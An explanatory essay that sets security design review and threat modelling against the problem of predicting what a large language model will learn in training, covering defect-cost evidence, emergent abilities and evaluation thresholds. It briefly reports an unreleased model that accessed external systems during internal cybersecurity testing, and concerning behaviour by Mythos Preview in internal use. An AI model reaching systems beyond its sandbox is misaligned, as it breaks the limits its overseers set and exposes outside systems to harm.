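# Security Review at Design Time and the Assessment of AI Capabilities Learned in Training

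## Reviewing a design and testing a trained model

In software security, a design review is a structured examination of a planned system for security flaws before anyone builds it. Engineers do it that early because the design determines most of what a program will do, and because they expect a flaw to cost less to fix in a diagram than in a running product. Developers of large AI models choose the data, computing power and training method, but the model picks up its abilities in training, so nobody can tell from the plan what the finished model will be able to do. Developers find that out largely by testing the model during or after training.

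### What a design review examines

Microsoft's guide for software teams, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, sets out a typical order of work. The team first writes down what the system is for, who will use it, which outside systems will connect to it and what data it will hold. It lists the assets, the things of value that need protection, from credit card numbers to customers' trust. Then it draws a data-flow diagram, which shows the main components and the data that passes between them. The team marks the diagram with trust boundaries, the lines between areas that deserve different degrees of trust, such as the public internet and a company's private network. Data that crosses one of these lines may need checking or blocking.

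The participants then use the diagram to work out what could go wrong. A common aid is STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing (falsely claiming an identity), tampering (changing data without authorisation), repudiation (doing something and then denying it), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). The team checks each element of the diagram for all six. Microsoft warns that the checklist can miss design flaws that only a person thinking like an attacker will catch. Microsoft also advises teams to challenge their own assumptions, for example that the open-source code they depend on contains nothing malicious.

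This process produces a threat model, a written account of what could go wrong with a system, who could cause it, and what the team will do about it. Microsoft suggests reserving at least two hours for the meeting, and expects the team to spend most of the first hour reaching a shared understanding of how the system works. The procedure depends on that understanding because the team applies the checklist to a description of the system.

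### How developers make a large model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before training, the developer chooses the model's architecture and size, a very large body of data, the amount of computing power, and an objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the steps. The model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, start at random values. At each position in a sequence, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that follows, computes an error, and adjusts the weights to make the true sequence more likely. It repeats this across all the training data.

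The average error is the loss. For a text of T tokens, with p the probability that the model gave to each token that in fact came next,

loss = (1/T) × the sum of −log₂ p over all T tokens.

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. The errors are 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, and the loss is their average, 1.75 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss, here about 3.4, as if the model were choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better for both. A token's error in bits is also the least storage it needs if a computer uses the model to compress the text, so researchers often describe a good predictor as a good compressor.

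To compare models, a developer measures loss on text that it kept out of the training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did this for 13 of its models with a fixed dataset drawn from its own code. Comparing models from different companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic, a rival developer, splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Without an adjustment for this, Anthropic's models score a lower perplexity per token even if they predict text no better.

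Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a usable one. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code, and behave as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Kaplan also notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. A loss figure can therefore help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds.

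During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. Each checkpoint is a working model, so engineers can test it while training continues or return to it if the run goes wrong.

### Compute, evaluations and thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A talk from the trading firm Jane Street, *Building Machine Learning Systems for a Trillion Trillion Floating Point Operations*, takes its title from the scale involved. A trillion trillion is 10²⁴, which would take a single chip about 32 years at a quadrillion operations a second. Developers know a model's training compute in advance, at least roughly, because they have to book the chips.

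A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do in a particular domain. In cybersecurity, the usual example is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, cautions that such exercises reproduce only limited aspects of real attacks.

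A test result also depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. A model that fails a hacking exercise in a plain chat window may pass once testers give it internet access and a set of programs. Some developers keep versions of their models that seldom refuse requests, because a refusal can hide an ability that an attacker could recover with modest effort. Elicitation improves after a model's release, often quickly, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin in the results or treating them as valid for a limited time.

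A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that the model, "with the right tools and access", can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Elicitation is therefore part of the threshold, and a team that tested Astra without suitable tools would not have measured the capability the threshold describes.

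### A password reset and a larger model

Suppose a team is planning a password-reset feature for a website. A user who has forgotten a password enters an email address. The server creates a long random code, stores it with an expiry time and emails a link containing it. The user follows the link and picks a new password. The feature is meant to do nothing else, and a reviewer can review it with STRIDE in an afternoon. An attacker might guess the code, so it must be long and work only once. If the page shows "no such account" for some addresses, it reveals who has an account, so it should show the same reply for every address. Someone could request a thousand resets and flood a user's inbox, so the server must limit requests. If the link contains the account's name in editable form, an attacker could change it to an administrator's.

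A programmer can still get the expiry check wrong, or a library can contain a flaw that nobody has found. But the list of intended functions is complete before anyone writes code, and nobody expects the finished feature to have abilities that aren't on the list.

A team planning a language model larger than its last one can write a plan that is just as exact, listing the number of weights and training tokens, the amount of training compute, and the tasks for reinforcement learning. But a reviewer who wants to know how good the model will be at finding flaws in other people's software won't find the answer in the plan. The pretraining objective doesn't help, because it is next-token prediction, the same as for the previous, less capable model.

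Something close to this happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In the model's system card of April 2026, which describes the model and its tests, Anthropic reported "a striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks over its previous frontier model. The company restricted access because the model was so skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Yet *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, and that the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. A reviewer would have found no security work in the training plan. They might well have guessed that a better programmer would also be better at spotting flaws, but the size of the gain, which decides whether a model needs special handling, would have been harder to predict.

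Even AI products with a single purpose have this difficulty in a milder form. *Developing AI Products Part 1*, an introduction for people starting AI businesses, notes that a wireframe (a sketch of the screens) may be enough to specify an ordinary web application, and that a team that can draw one can probably build the application. A wireframe can't show how safe a self-driving car must be, and a team can hardly know how accurate its system will get until it has examined its data and run experiments. A team building a single-purpose product at least knows which ability to measure, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed list of abilities to test.

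In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, starts from the same contrast. He writes that the many techniques used in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler and less interpretable process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. From a distance, though, modern AI might look like the software of earlier decades, built with many techniques that each target a specific capability. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, he expects further transformative capabilities as loss keeps falling, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He allows that developers may not be testing for them today.

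Pachocki has a reason to put prediction at the centre, since he is arguing for perplexity as a common yardstick. Others give post-training a larger part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that a measure of pretraining alone misses at least half the picture, and some of the capabilities Kaplan lists under reinforcement learning, such as writing code, are ones that developers aim for. A reviewer can therefore learn something from a list of reinforcement-learning tasks. Mythos Preview suggests that such a list has limits, because its tasks were in coding and reasoning but the ability that caused concern was in security.

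Design review still works for the harness around a model, meaning the tools it can call, the networks it can reach and the permissions it holds. The harness is ordinary software with a diagram and trust boundaries, so a team can review it as it would a password reset. Developers also write threat models for the model itself, usually with outside experts. The Frontier Model Forum describes these as based on historical data and experts' analysis of *projected* capabilities, so developers are working from a forecast rather than the specification a software team would have.

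### When a review can take place

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment. Training is part of research, and a developer can hold a review before training as well as during it. Someone can therefore examine a model, or the plan for one, at four points. At each point, the reviewer has to ask what can be known about the model so far and what the developer can still change.

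| Review point | What there is to examine | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The plan, forecasts, results from earlier models | Data, compute, objective, safeguards, whether to train at all |
| During training | Loss so far, tests of checkpoints | The rest of the run, its safeguards, whether to continue |
| Before staff use | Tests of a model that is finished or nearly so | Which staff may use it, with what tools and monitoring |
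| Before release | Assessment of the trained model, experience from staff use | Who gets access, under what safeguards, whether to release |

In real projects, design review and testing overlap. Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, so a developer can pause for review between pretraining and reinforcement learning. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. The company used the pause to strengthen safeguards, and it was also tightening sandboxing (the isolation of a model from other systems), network access and permissions. These controls are all part of the harness, and a design review could have examined them before the incident.

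A month later the company argued that such stops should be routine. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. The company said it was working towards that standard, and that AI developers may struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

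There is little time to test a model before staff use it, and the tests are artificial. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) before staff could use it more widely as an agent that carries out tasks on its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that, by Anthropic's own account, the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use inside the company. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model, which staff were using while development continued, so a review before staff use can take place well before the model is final.

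Finally, Anthropic let a group of large technology companies, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations use the model, and set aside $100 million in usage credits for them. It wanted them to find and patch flaws in their own code before this model or a similar one became widely available.

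## How software design review works and what it saves

A reviewer working from a plan needs an order in which to question it. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, proposes four questions: what the team is working on, what could go wrong, how the team will respond, and whether it did a good job. Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, worked out their wording between 2006 and 2014. The questions don't prescribe a method, so a team can answer the second one with STRIDE or a whiteboard discussion.

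### Four questions about a password reset

In another version of the password-reset example, the website is new, and the team has not yet built its sign-in system, mobile app or separate billing service.

The team members settle what they are working on by drawing the user's browser, the web server, the account database and the email provider, with arrows for the reset request, the emailed link and the new password. Someone adds the app and the billing service, because both need to know who is signed in. The team plans for the server to issue a signed token at sign-in, a short piece of data that proves who the user is for the next 30 days. Each service will check the signature itself, which avoids a call to the account database. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" can lead a team to analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are hard to change.

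The team then lists what can go wrong, such as the guessable code and the flooded inbox. Someone also asks why people reset their passwords, and one reason is that a thief has the old one. The user picks a new password, but the thief signed in yesterday and holds a token that works for another 29 days. Nothing in the diagram makes the billing service stop accepting that token. Microsoft's *Insecure design*, a training page for developers, states that "a perfect implementation can't fix an insecure design." Here, a programmer could build the design without a single mistake and the thief would still be in the account.

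A team can generally respond to a threat by reducing the risk, eliminating it, accepting it or transferring it to someone else. Here the team decides to reduce it. Tokens will last ten minutes, the app will renew them in the background, and the account server will refuse to renew any sign-in older than the latest reset. Changing the design this way means adding one arrow to the diagram and a few sentences of text.

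If the team found the flaw a year after launch, it would have to change three services and every copy of the app on customers' phones, because the old app can't renew a token. Until customers updated, the team would have to keep accepting 30-day tokens or lock those customers out. Shostack warns that changing an interface other software relies on can cause this kind of cascade. A team that finds a flaw late also has fewer choices, and often has to argue about priorities.

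The thief still has up to ten minutes of access. Microsoft considers a partial fix like this much better than none, since it can limit the damage or give defenders time to notice. Microsoft also tells teams to log every threat in their usual work tracker, rate its severity, and test that the fix works as intended. Here a tester could sign in on two devices, reset the password on one, and time how long the other keeps its access.

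The last question is whether the team did a good job. At first, answering it meant checking mechanically that a diagram existed and that someone had filed and fixed the threats. Shostack now also asks participants whether they would do it again and, over the longer term, looks for fewer or milder findings from penetration tests and incidents. These checks can't prove that the list of threats was complete, because a team that hadn't thought of the thief could still have passed every check.

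### From Boehm's curve to "shift left"

The economic argument for design review is older than the security practice. The software engineer Barry Boehm reported in 1976 that errors cost more to fix the later a team finds them, and drew the relationship as a curve in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, trace the curve to data from large systems of the 1970s at IBM, the aerospace contractor TRW, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs. On large projects, the cost of a fix rose about 100-fold before delivery. Boehm drew a flatter line for small projects, which later accounts often omit.

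The usual explanation is that later work builds on earlier work, as it does in the token example. Changing one sentence in a requirements document can require changes to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of manuals.

The phrase "shift left" came from testing and means doing work earlier, which is further left on a timeline. *Shift-Left Testing* (Smith, 2001), an article in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, describes a project at Digital/Compaq to replace the log-in system of the company's Unix operating system. Larry Smith, a test engineer, joined on the first day, went to the developers' meetings and wrote his test specification while they wrote the functional one. A test program can't easily tell whether new log-in code has run correctly, because a successful log-in looks the same either way, so Smith added a line to his specification asking for certain messages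 in the system log. The request added almost no work at that stage, and he thought it would probably have been impractical once much of the code existed.

Smith also ran his tests on developers' machines before each official build. He estimated that this cut the test hardware he needed for most builds by at least 75 per cent. But most of the work he moved earlier was testing code that already ran, and only the log messages involved a change to a design. He called it "well known" that bugs found early are cheaper to fix, but gave no source.

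*Insecure design* extends "shift left" to security work done "even before we write the first line of code", through threat modelling and established design patterns. It also tells teams to repeat the threat model whenever the design or the code changes. Microsoft's guide to design review says that adding security during design is "much cheaper and less risky" than adding it afterwards, but gives no figure.

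### The source of the 100-to-1 ratio

Other writers do give a figure, and many credit it to IBM. It comes from a textbook by Roger Pressman, who wrote that an error costing 1 unit to correct during design would cost 6.5 units just before testing, 15 during testing, and 60 to 100 after release. Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book about poorly supported claims in software engineering, searched for the source and published his findings in a note, *Rubric*.

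Pressman cited 1981 course notes titled "Implementing Software Inspections", from the IBM Systems Sciences Institute. Bossavit found that the institute was a corporate training programme in Los Angeles. He concluded that nobody should call the ratios "an IBM study", because there is no sign that the institute collected the data. If project data ever existed, they date from 1981 at the latest and possibly from as early as 1967.

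Bossavit's finding leaves open whether the ratio was roughly right for its time. *Why I don’t Myth the Old Days* (2023), a reply on the Off the Wall Security blog, argues that the ratio belonged to a completely different era of software development. Programmers in the 1970s often worked with punched cards and waited for the machine to return results, so a late correction could well have been very slow. But that is also a reason to doubt that the ratio applies today, and nobody can check the original.

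Boehm's evidence has also drawn criticism. TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) reports Bossavit's view that Boehm misrepresented the few studies he cited, one of which found a 2-to-1 ratio in the opposite direction. Menzies and colleagues looked for other evidence from real projects and found five sources besides the four behind Boehm's curve. They also examined a 2004 NASA report that listed nine "studies" of the effect. Only one, Boehm's book, used real project data, and four were fictitious examples.

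These numbers are still cited. *The Days Before Zero Day* (Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson, 2016), a paper on the economics of secure software, reproduces a table in which a fix costs 50 to 177 times as much in testing, and 100 to 1,000 times as much in operation, as it does at the requirements stage.

### What 171 projects showed

Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 commercial projects that ran in 45 organisations between 2006 and 2014. The median project had six people and lasted 61 days. Every project used the Team Software Process, a method from Carnegie Mellon University in which developers log their working time to the minute and record each defect, the phase where it arose and the phase where it was removed.

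A defect was any change needed to make a product correct after its author had considered it finished, so a spelling mistake found in review counted. The researchers calculated the time to fix a defect by dividing the total time spent on a review or test, including repairs, by the number of defects found. They grouped defects by the phase in which they arose and compared fixing times across the later phases. They counted a difference only if it was statistically significant at 99 per cent confidence and more than trivial.

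The table gives median minutes per defect. A dash means that the researchers had fewer than 30 cases.

| Where the defect arose | Earliest check | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| Planning | 8 | 24 | – | – |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

A design defect took 11 minutes to fix when found in a design review and 13 when found in a system test. Only planning defects showed a rise that passed both statistical tests, from 8 minutes to 24. Requirements defects found in integration testing also took about two and a half times as long to fix, but the times varied so widely that the difference could be noise. Even among the slowest tenth of fixes, the steepest rise was only threefold, from 42 minutes to 126, for requirements defects not found until system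 test.

These results are strong evidence against a universal law, but weaker evidence about the flaws that a security review looks for. About a quarter of the fixes were to documentation, and the study did not separate severe defects from minor ones. The projects were mostly small, and their process heavily emphasized early inspection. The data also did not cover anything after release, where Pressman's figure of 60 to 100 applies. Menzies and colleagues reply that earlier papers had reported steep increases well before delivery, so the data should have shown some trace of them. That is evidence against Boehm's curve, but it doesn't establish the cost of patching a product that customers are already using. Menzies and colleagues also accept that the old effect may persist in complex architectures, where an early decision can become too expensive to reverse.

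### The return on early security work

Kevin Soo Hoo, Andrew Sudbury and Andrew Jaquith tried to estimate the return on security work in particular in *Tangible ROI Through Secure Software Engineering* (2001). They worked with @stake, a security consultancy that sold this kind of early review. According to Berinato's *Finally, a Real Return on Security Spending*, the team spent 18 months gathering more than 500 entries from nearly 100 companies. It found little earlier research on the cost of security flaws, so it assumed that security bugs are like any other bugs and borrowed from the literature on software quality. That literature included a 1981 study that reported that a dollar spent on a fix during design saves $99 later.

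In SC Media's *Costs Versus Benefits in Securing Your Applications*, an @stake director reported that the firm's results showed a return on secure engineering of 12 to 21 per cent, which was highest when the analysis took place during design. Morana's (2006) consulting slides, *Building Security Into The Software Life Cycle*, break the same range down by stage. Each $100,000 spent brought a net saving of $21,000 at design, $15,000 at implementation and $12,000 at testing. Morana attributes the underlying data to "a study (IBM)".

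The SC Media article relies on Pressman's claim that a fix costing $1 at design costs $60 to $100 after release. It also gives an example of four security defects that cost $24,000 to fix during testing and would have cost nearly $160,000 after deployment. The second figure is the first multiplied by 100/15, the ratio of Pressman's upper figure for released software to his figure for testing. The $160,000 therefore looks like a calculation from Pressman's figures rather than an actual expense, and it can't serve as separate evidence for them.

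Treating security bugs as ordinary bugs could also bias the result the other way. An ordinary defect may go unnoticed in a released product for years, but attackers search for security flaws, and a break-in can cost far more than the repair. In @stake's own briefing, *The Injustice of Insecure Software*, Germanow, Wysopal and colleagues (2002) called the return on secure engineering "still an inexact science", though they also cited the Soo Hoo paper as proof that early work is far more effective.

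A separate @stake survey covered 45 business applications. Wysopal (2004) reported in a post to the Secure Coding mailing list that 70 per cent of the defects were design flaws that threat modelling and design review could have caught before anyone wrote code. In 27 per cent of the applications, nothing stopped an attacker from guessing passwords repeatedly. A reviewer with a diagram of the sign-in page would have had a good chance of asking about that. However, the people who judged that reviews could have caught these flaws already knew about them and worked for a firm that sold the reviews.

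Early review also costs money. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* argues that people who promise savings tend to leave out the expense of finding mistakes early, which can exceed the expense of finding them late. For example, users who won't read a requirements document may be willing to try a working program. Heitzenrater and Simpson include this expense in a mathematical model in *Software Security Investment*. They assume that a review finds a flaw with probability 0.6 and a test with probability 0.3, and that a review costs three times as much as a test. With no reviews or tests, the return on security spending in the model is 25.1. It rises to 34.5 with one review and one test, and to 44.6 with eight reviews and 24 tests, then falls to 42.6 with 25 of each. These figures come from assumed inputs, not measurements, but they show how early work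 can be worth its cost up to a point, beyond which more of it is wasteful.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than 100 to 1. Most defects seem to cost about the same to fix whenever a team finds them before release, at least in small, disciplined projects. A minority cost much more, and these tend to be design problems. Wayne (2021) tentatively reached this view in the newsletter *Computer Things* after reading the research. He cites an analysis by Dewayne Perry in which the bugs that took six days or more to fix were problems such as features interfering with one another and poor system-wide performance. Wayne thinks such problems are easier to catch in requirements and models than in code. A design review is therefore worth holding to catch the few flaws that many other parts will come to depend on, such as the 30-day token. A team has less reason to hurry to find the rest.

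### The premise in exact form

A design review can work only if the design describes what the system will do. The review assumes that, apart from coding errors, the finished system can do only what its specification describes. If nobody specified and built a way to delete accounts, for example, the system can't delete accounts. A reviewer who finds nothing dangerous in the specification can therefore approve the system before anyone builds it, and leave coding errors to code review and testing.

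Engineers rely on this premise every day, and it is close enough to the truth for most features. Three well-known cases from software and hardware show where it fails.

**Log4Shell.** Log4j is a free library that many Java programs use to write their logs. For convenience, its developers made it look up and insert a value whenever a log message contained an expression in a special format. In 2013 they extended this to lookups through JNDI, a Java interface that can fetch objects from other servers. In December 2021 the public learned that an attacker could use this feature to make a program contact a hostile server and run code from it. The attacker could do this by typing such an expression into any field that the program would log, such as the email box on a password-reset page.

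The lookup was a feature that worked as Log4j's developers had designed it. A data-flow diagram of Log4j would have shown text from strangers triggering a connection to an outside server, and a reviewer could have asked why a logging tool needed that. For the developers, the dangerous behaviour was inside S and the premise held, but they lacked a review that questioned the behaviour. The thousands of teams that used the library had, at most, a box marked "logging" in their own diagrams. Nobody on those teams had specified or built remote lookups, yet their products could perform them because a program inherits the features of every library it includes.

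In January 2018, Paul Kocher and other researchers published Spectre, an attack on the way modern processors save time. When a program reaches a check such as "is this position inside the list?", the processor may predict the answer and continue before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results. An attacker can train the processor to predict "yes", then request a position outside the list, where a secret byte is stored. The processor reads the byte and uses it to choose which part of memory to load into its cache, a small store of recently used data. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the loaded data stays in the cache. The attacker times a series of memory reads, finds the one that is unusually fast, and works out the byte from it.

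The processor followed its specification throughout. The specification defined what each instruction would leave in the registers and in memory, but not how long a read would take, so a reviewer could have approved every line of it and missed the leak. Researchers had known for years that timing could leak secrets, and chip designers had been using this kind of guesswork since the 1990s, but few people thought to review it for leaks. The repairs also came late. Manufacturers could not change the design of chips already in customers' machines, so software makers had to add workarounds, some of which slowed programs down.

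**Unintended programs.** The security researcher Thomas Dullien goes further in *Weird Machines, Exploitability, and Provable Unexploitability* (2017), arguing that a programmer has in mind a small machine with a limited number of states. For the password reset, these might be "waiting for a code", "code accepted" and "password changed". The real computer has vastly more states, and the program makes it imitate the small machine. A bug can push the computer into a state that corresponds to nothing the programmer intended. The program's instructions keep running, but they now turn one unintended state into another, and the attacker's input determines which states follow.

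In effect, the attacker has a new computer to program, which Dullien calls a weird machine. Its instructions are fragments of the original program, used in ways nobody planned, and an exploit is a program written for it. Some coding errors therefore let an attacker assemble behaviours that appear nowhere in the specification or the source code, including taking full control of the computer running the original program. The usual allowance for coding errors underestimates these because it counts each error as one wrong behaviour added to B, such as a reset code that expires an hour late.

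Dullien also shows that a designer can address this. He considers a small server that stores secrets and returns each one only to someone with the right password, and he lets the attacker flip a single bit of its memory. The attacker can exploit the server if it keeps its records in a linked list, where each record holds the memory address of the next. But Dullien proves that if the server stores the records one after another in a plain array, the attacker gains no real advantage over guessing passwords. Both versions meet the same specification, so a reviewer who read only the specification would have no reason to prefer the array. The attack on the linked-list version starts from an identifiable fault, but no one can identify such a fault for a capability that a model has learned in training.

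## Why a model's design does not fix its capabilities

A training plan sets the model's architecture, data, compute and objective, but a reviewer can't tell from any of the four what the finished model will be able to do.

### What each part of the plan leaves open

Most large language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which control how much each earlier token counts towards the next prediction. The design sets the number of layers and heads, but training determines what each head does. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed this process in small models. Early in training, a head weighted all the earlier text roughly equally. Later it switched to a definite pattern, such as putting most of its weight on the previous token,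 and the model suddenly became able to continue a repeated sequence.

Pretraining data doesn't come with a list of the tasks a model can learn from it. OpenAI didn't train GPT-3 specifically to do arithmetic, yet *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, reports that the largest version was reliable at two-digit sums and usually right on three-digit ones. The researchers searched the training data for the test problems to check whether the model had memorised them. They also noticed mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggested that the model was attempting the calculation.

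Models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ widely in what they can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) identifies 14 tasks on which a version of Google's PaLM did better than chance while GPT-3 and another Google model, LaMDA, did not, although that version of PaLM had fewer weights and used less training compute. Better data may explain the difference, but nobody had run the expensive experiments needed to separate the possible causes. Post-training adds more variation. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that it can change a model's scores a great deal without any change in pretraining compute.

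A model's capabilities are just as hard to predict from its training objective. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers, who knew GPT-3's design best, thought the architecture or the next-token objective might be the cause, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Google later got PaLM above chance without any such redesign, by increasing its size from 62 billion to 540 billion weights.

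### The first reports of sudden abilities

GPT-3's arithmetic improved sharply between its second-largest version and its largest. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), lists accuracy on three-digit addition as 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion weights, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. Loss, however, fell smoothly as models grew.

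Wei and colleagues called such cases emergent abilities, meaning abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could have predicted them by extending the smaller models' scores. On a chart, the score stays near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs well above it. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3's score began to climb at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, but LaMDA's did not until about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did far better.

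Wei and colleagues also considered whether the scoring caused the jumps. On six tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose accuracy had not improved. They did not think this settled the question, because they could not tell from the loss at what model size accuracy would rise. They also saw jumps on classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to get a long answer completely right.

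### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes apparently sudden gains in ability mainly to how tests are scored. Suppose a test gives credit only for a perfect answer of L tokens, and the model gets each token right with probability p. If errors are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is p^L. As a model grows and its loss falls smoothly, p rises smoothly too, but the score on a long answer stays near zero until p is close to 1, then rises sharply.

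With an answer of 20 tokens, the figures are:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 67% |

Counting wrong tokens shows steady progress down the middle column, while marking whole answers right or wrong shows a model going from barely able to do the task to usually able. A short test makes the change look even more sudden. At p = 0.70 the model gets about one answer in 1,250 right, so a test of 100 questions will usually record no correct answers and the model will seem to lack the ability altogether. Errors in real answers are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula gives curves of the same general shape as the published ones.

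"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how answers are scored. The paper first looks at GPT-3 models multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the same answers were scored by the number of tokens that needed correcting, most of the suddenness went away. With more questions, even the smallest model turned out to be better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scores. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model ranks the correct option highest. The paper also produces a "jump" in a simple image model by counting only the images it reproduced to within a chosen error.

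Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported Schaeffer's view that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. The paper makes the narrower claim that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it says that nothing in it shows that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

Berti and colleagues doubt that scores giving partial credit measure the right thing. For example, the sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 has one token wrong by the paper's count, but its answer is off by 7,000. They also object to the paper's statistical test for jumps, which required the total gain to be more than 100 times the typical step from one model to the next. If four models scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the total gain would be only 8.5 times the typical step. A few tasks, including translation from French to English, had shown jumps even under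 scores that gave partial credit.

### Loss levels and random seeds

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same English and Chinese text and tested checkpoints from each. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start. The other four tests were an exam and a set of mathematical word problems in each language. On these, all three models stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, or roughly 3.2 bits per token, and then began to improve.

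The researchers then rescored the exams by the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually, and the turning point remained. This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring does not explain every case. But a loss of 2.2 cannot serve as a general warning level, because loss figures for models trained on different text are not directly comparable. The researchers also found the threshold by watching models cross it, and they warn that larger models may have others.

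Research from 2025 and 2026 has turned to the role of chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to add long numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly could not. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. A developer who trains one model at each size could therefore see either a sudden leap or a steady climb by chance.

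The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous score based on loss. They found a similar split in a real language model with half a billion weights. They made 80 copies, randomly reset part of each, and trained them further on a mixture of news and exam questions. Some copies learned to answer in multiple-choice form and others didn't. A model three times as large learned to do so every time on the same mixture. For some abilities and model sizes, even a complete training plan does not determine whether the model will have the ability. Nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a frontier model to see whether this is also true at that scale.

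Baherwani and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model. They studied ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a public family of models with saved checkpoints. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a simple repeated sequence. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned it, though at different points in training. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, they recovered most of the ability. This suggests a real change in the model's workings, although the tasks were elementary and every model had fewer than a billion weights.

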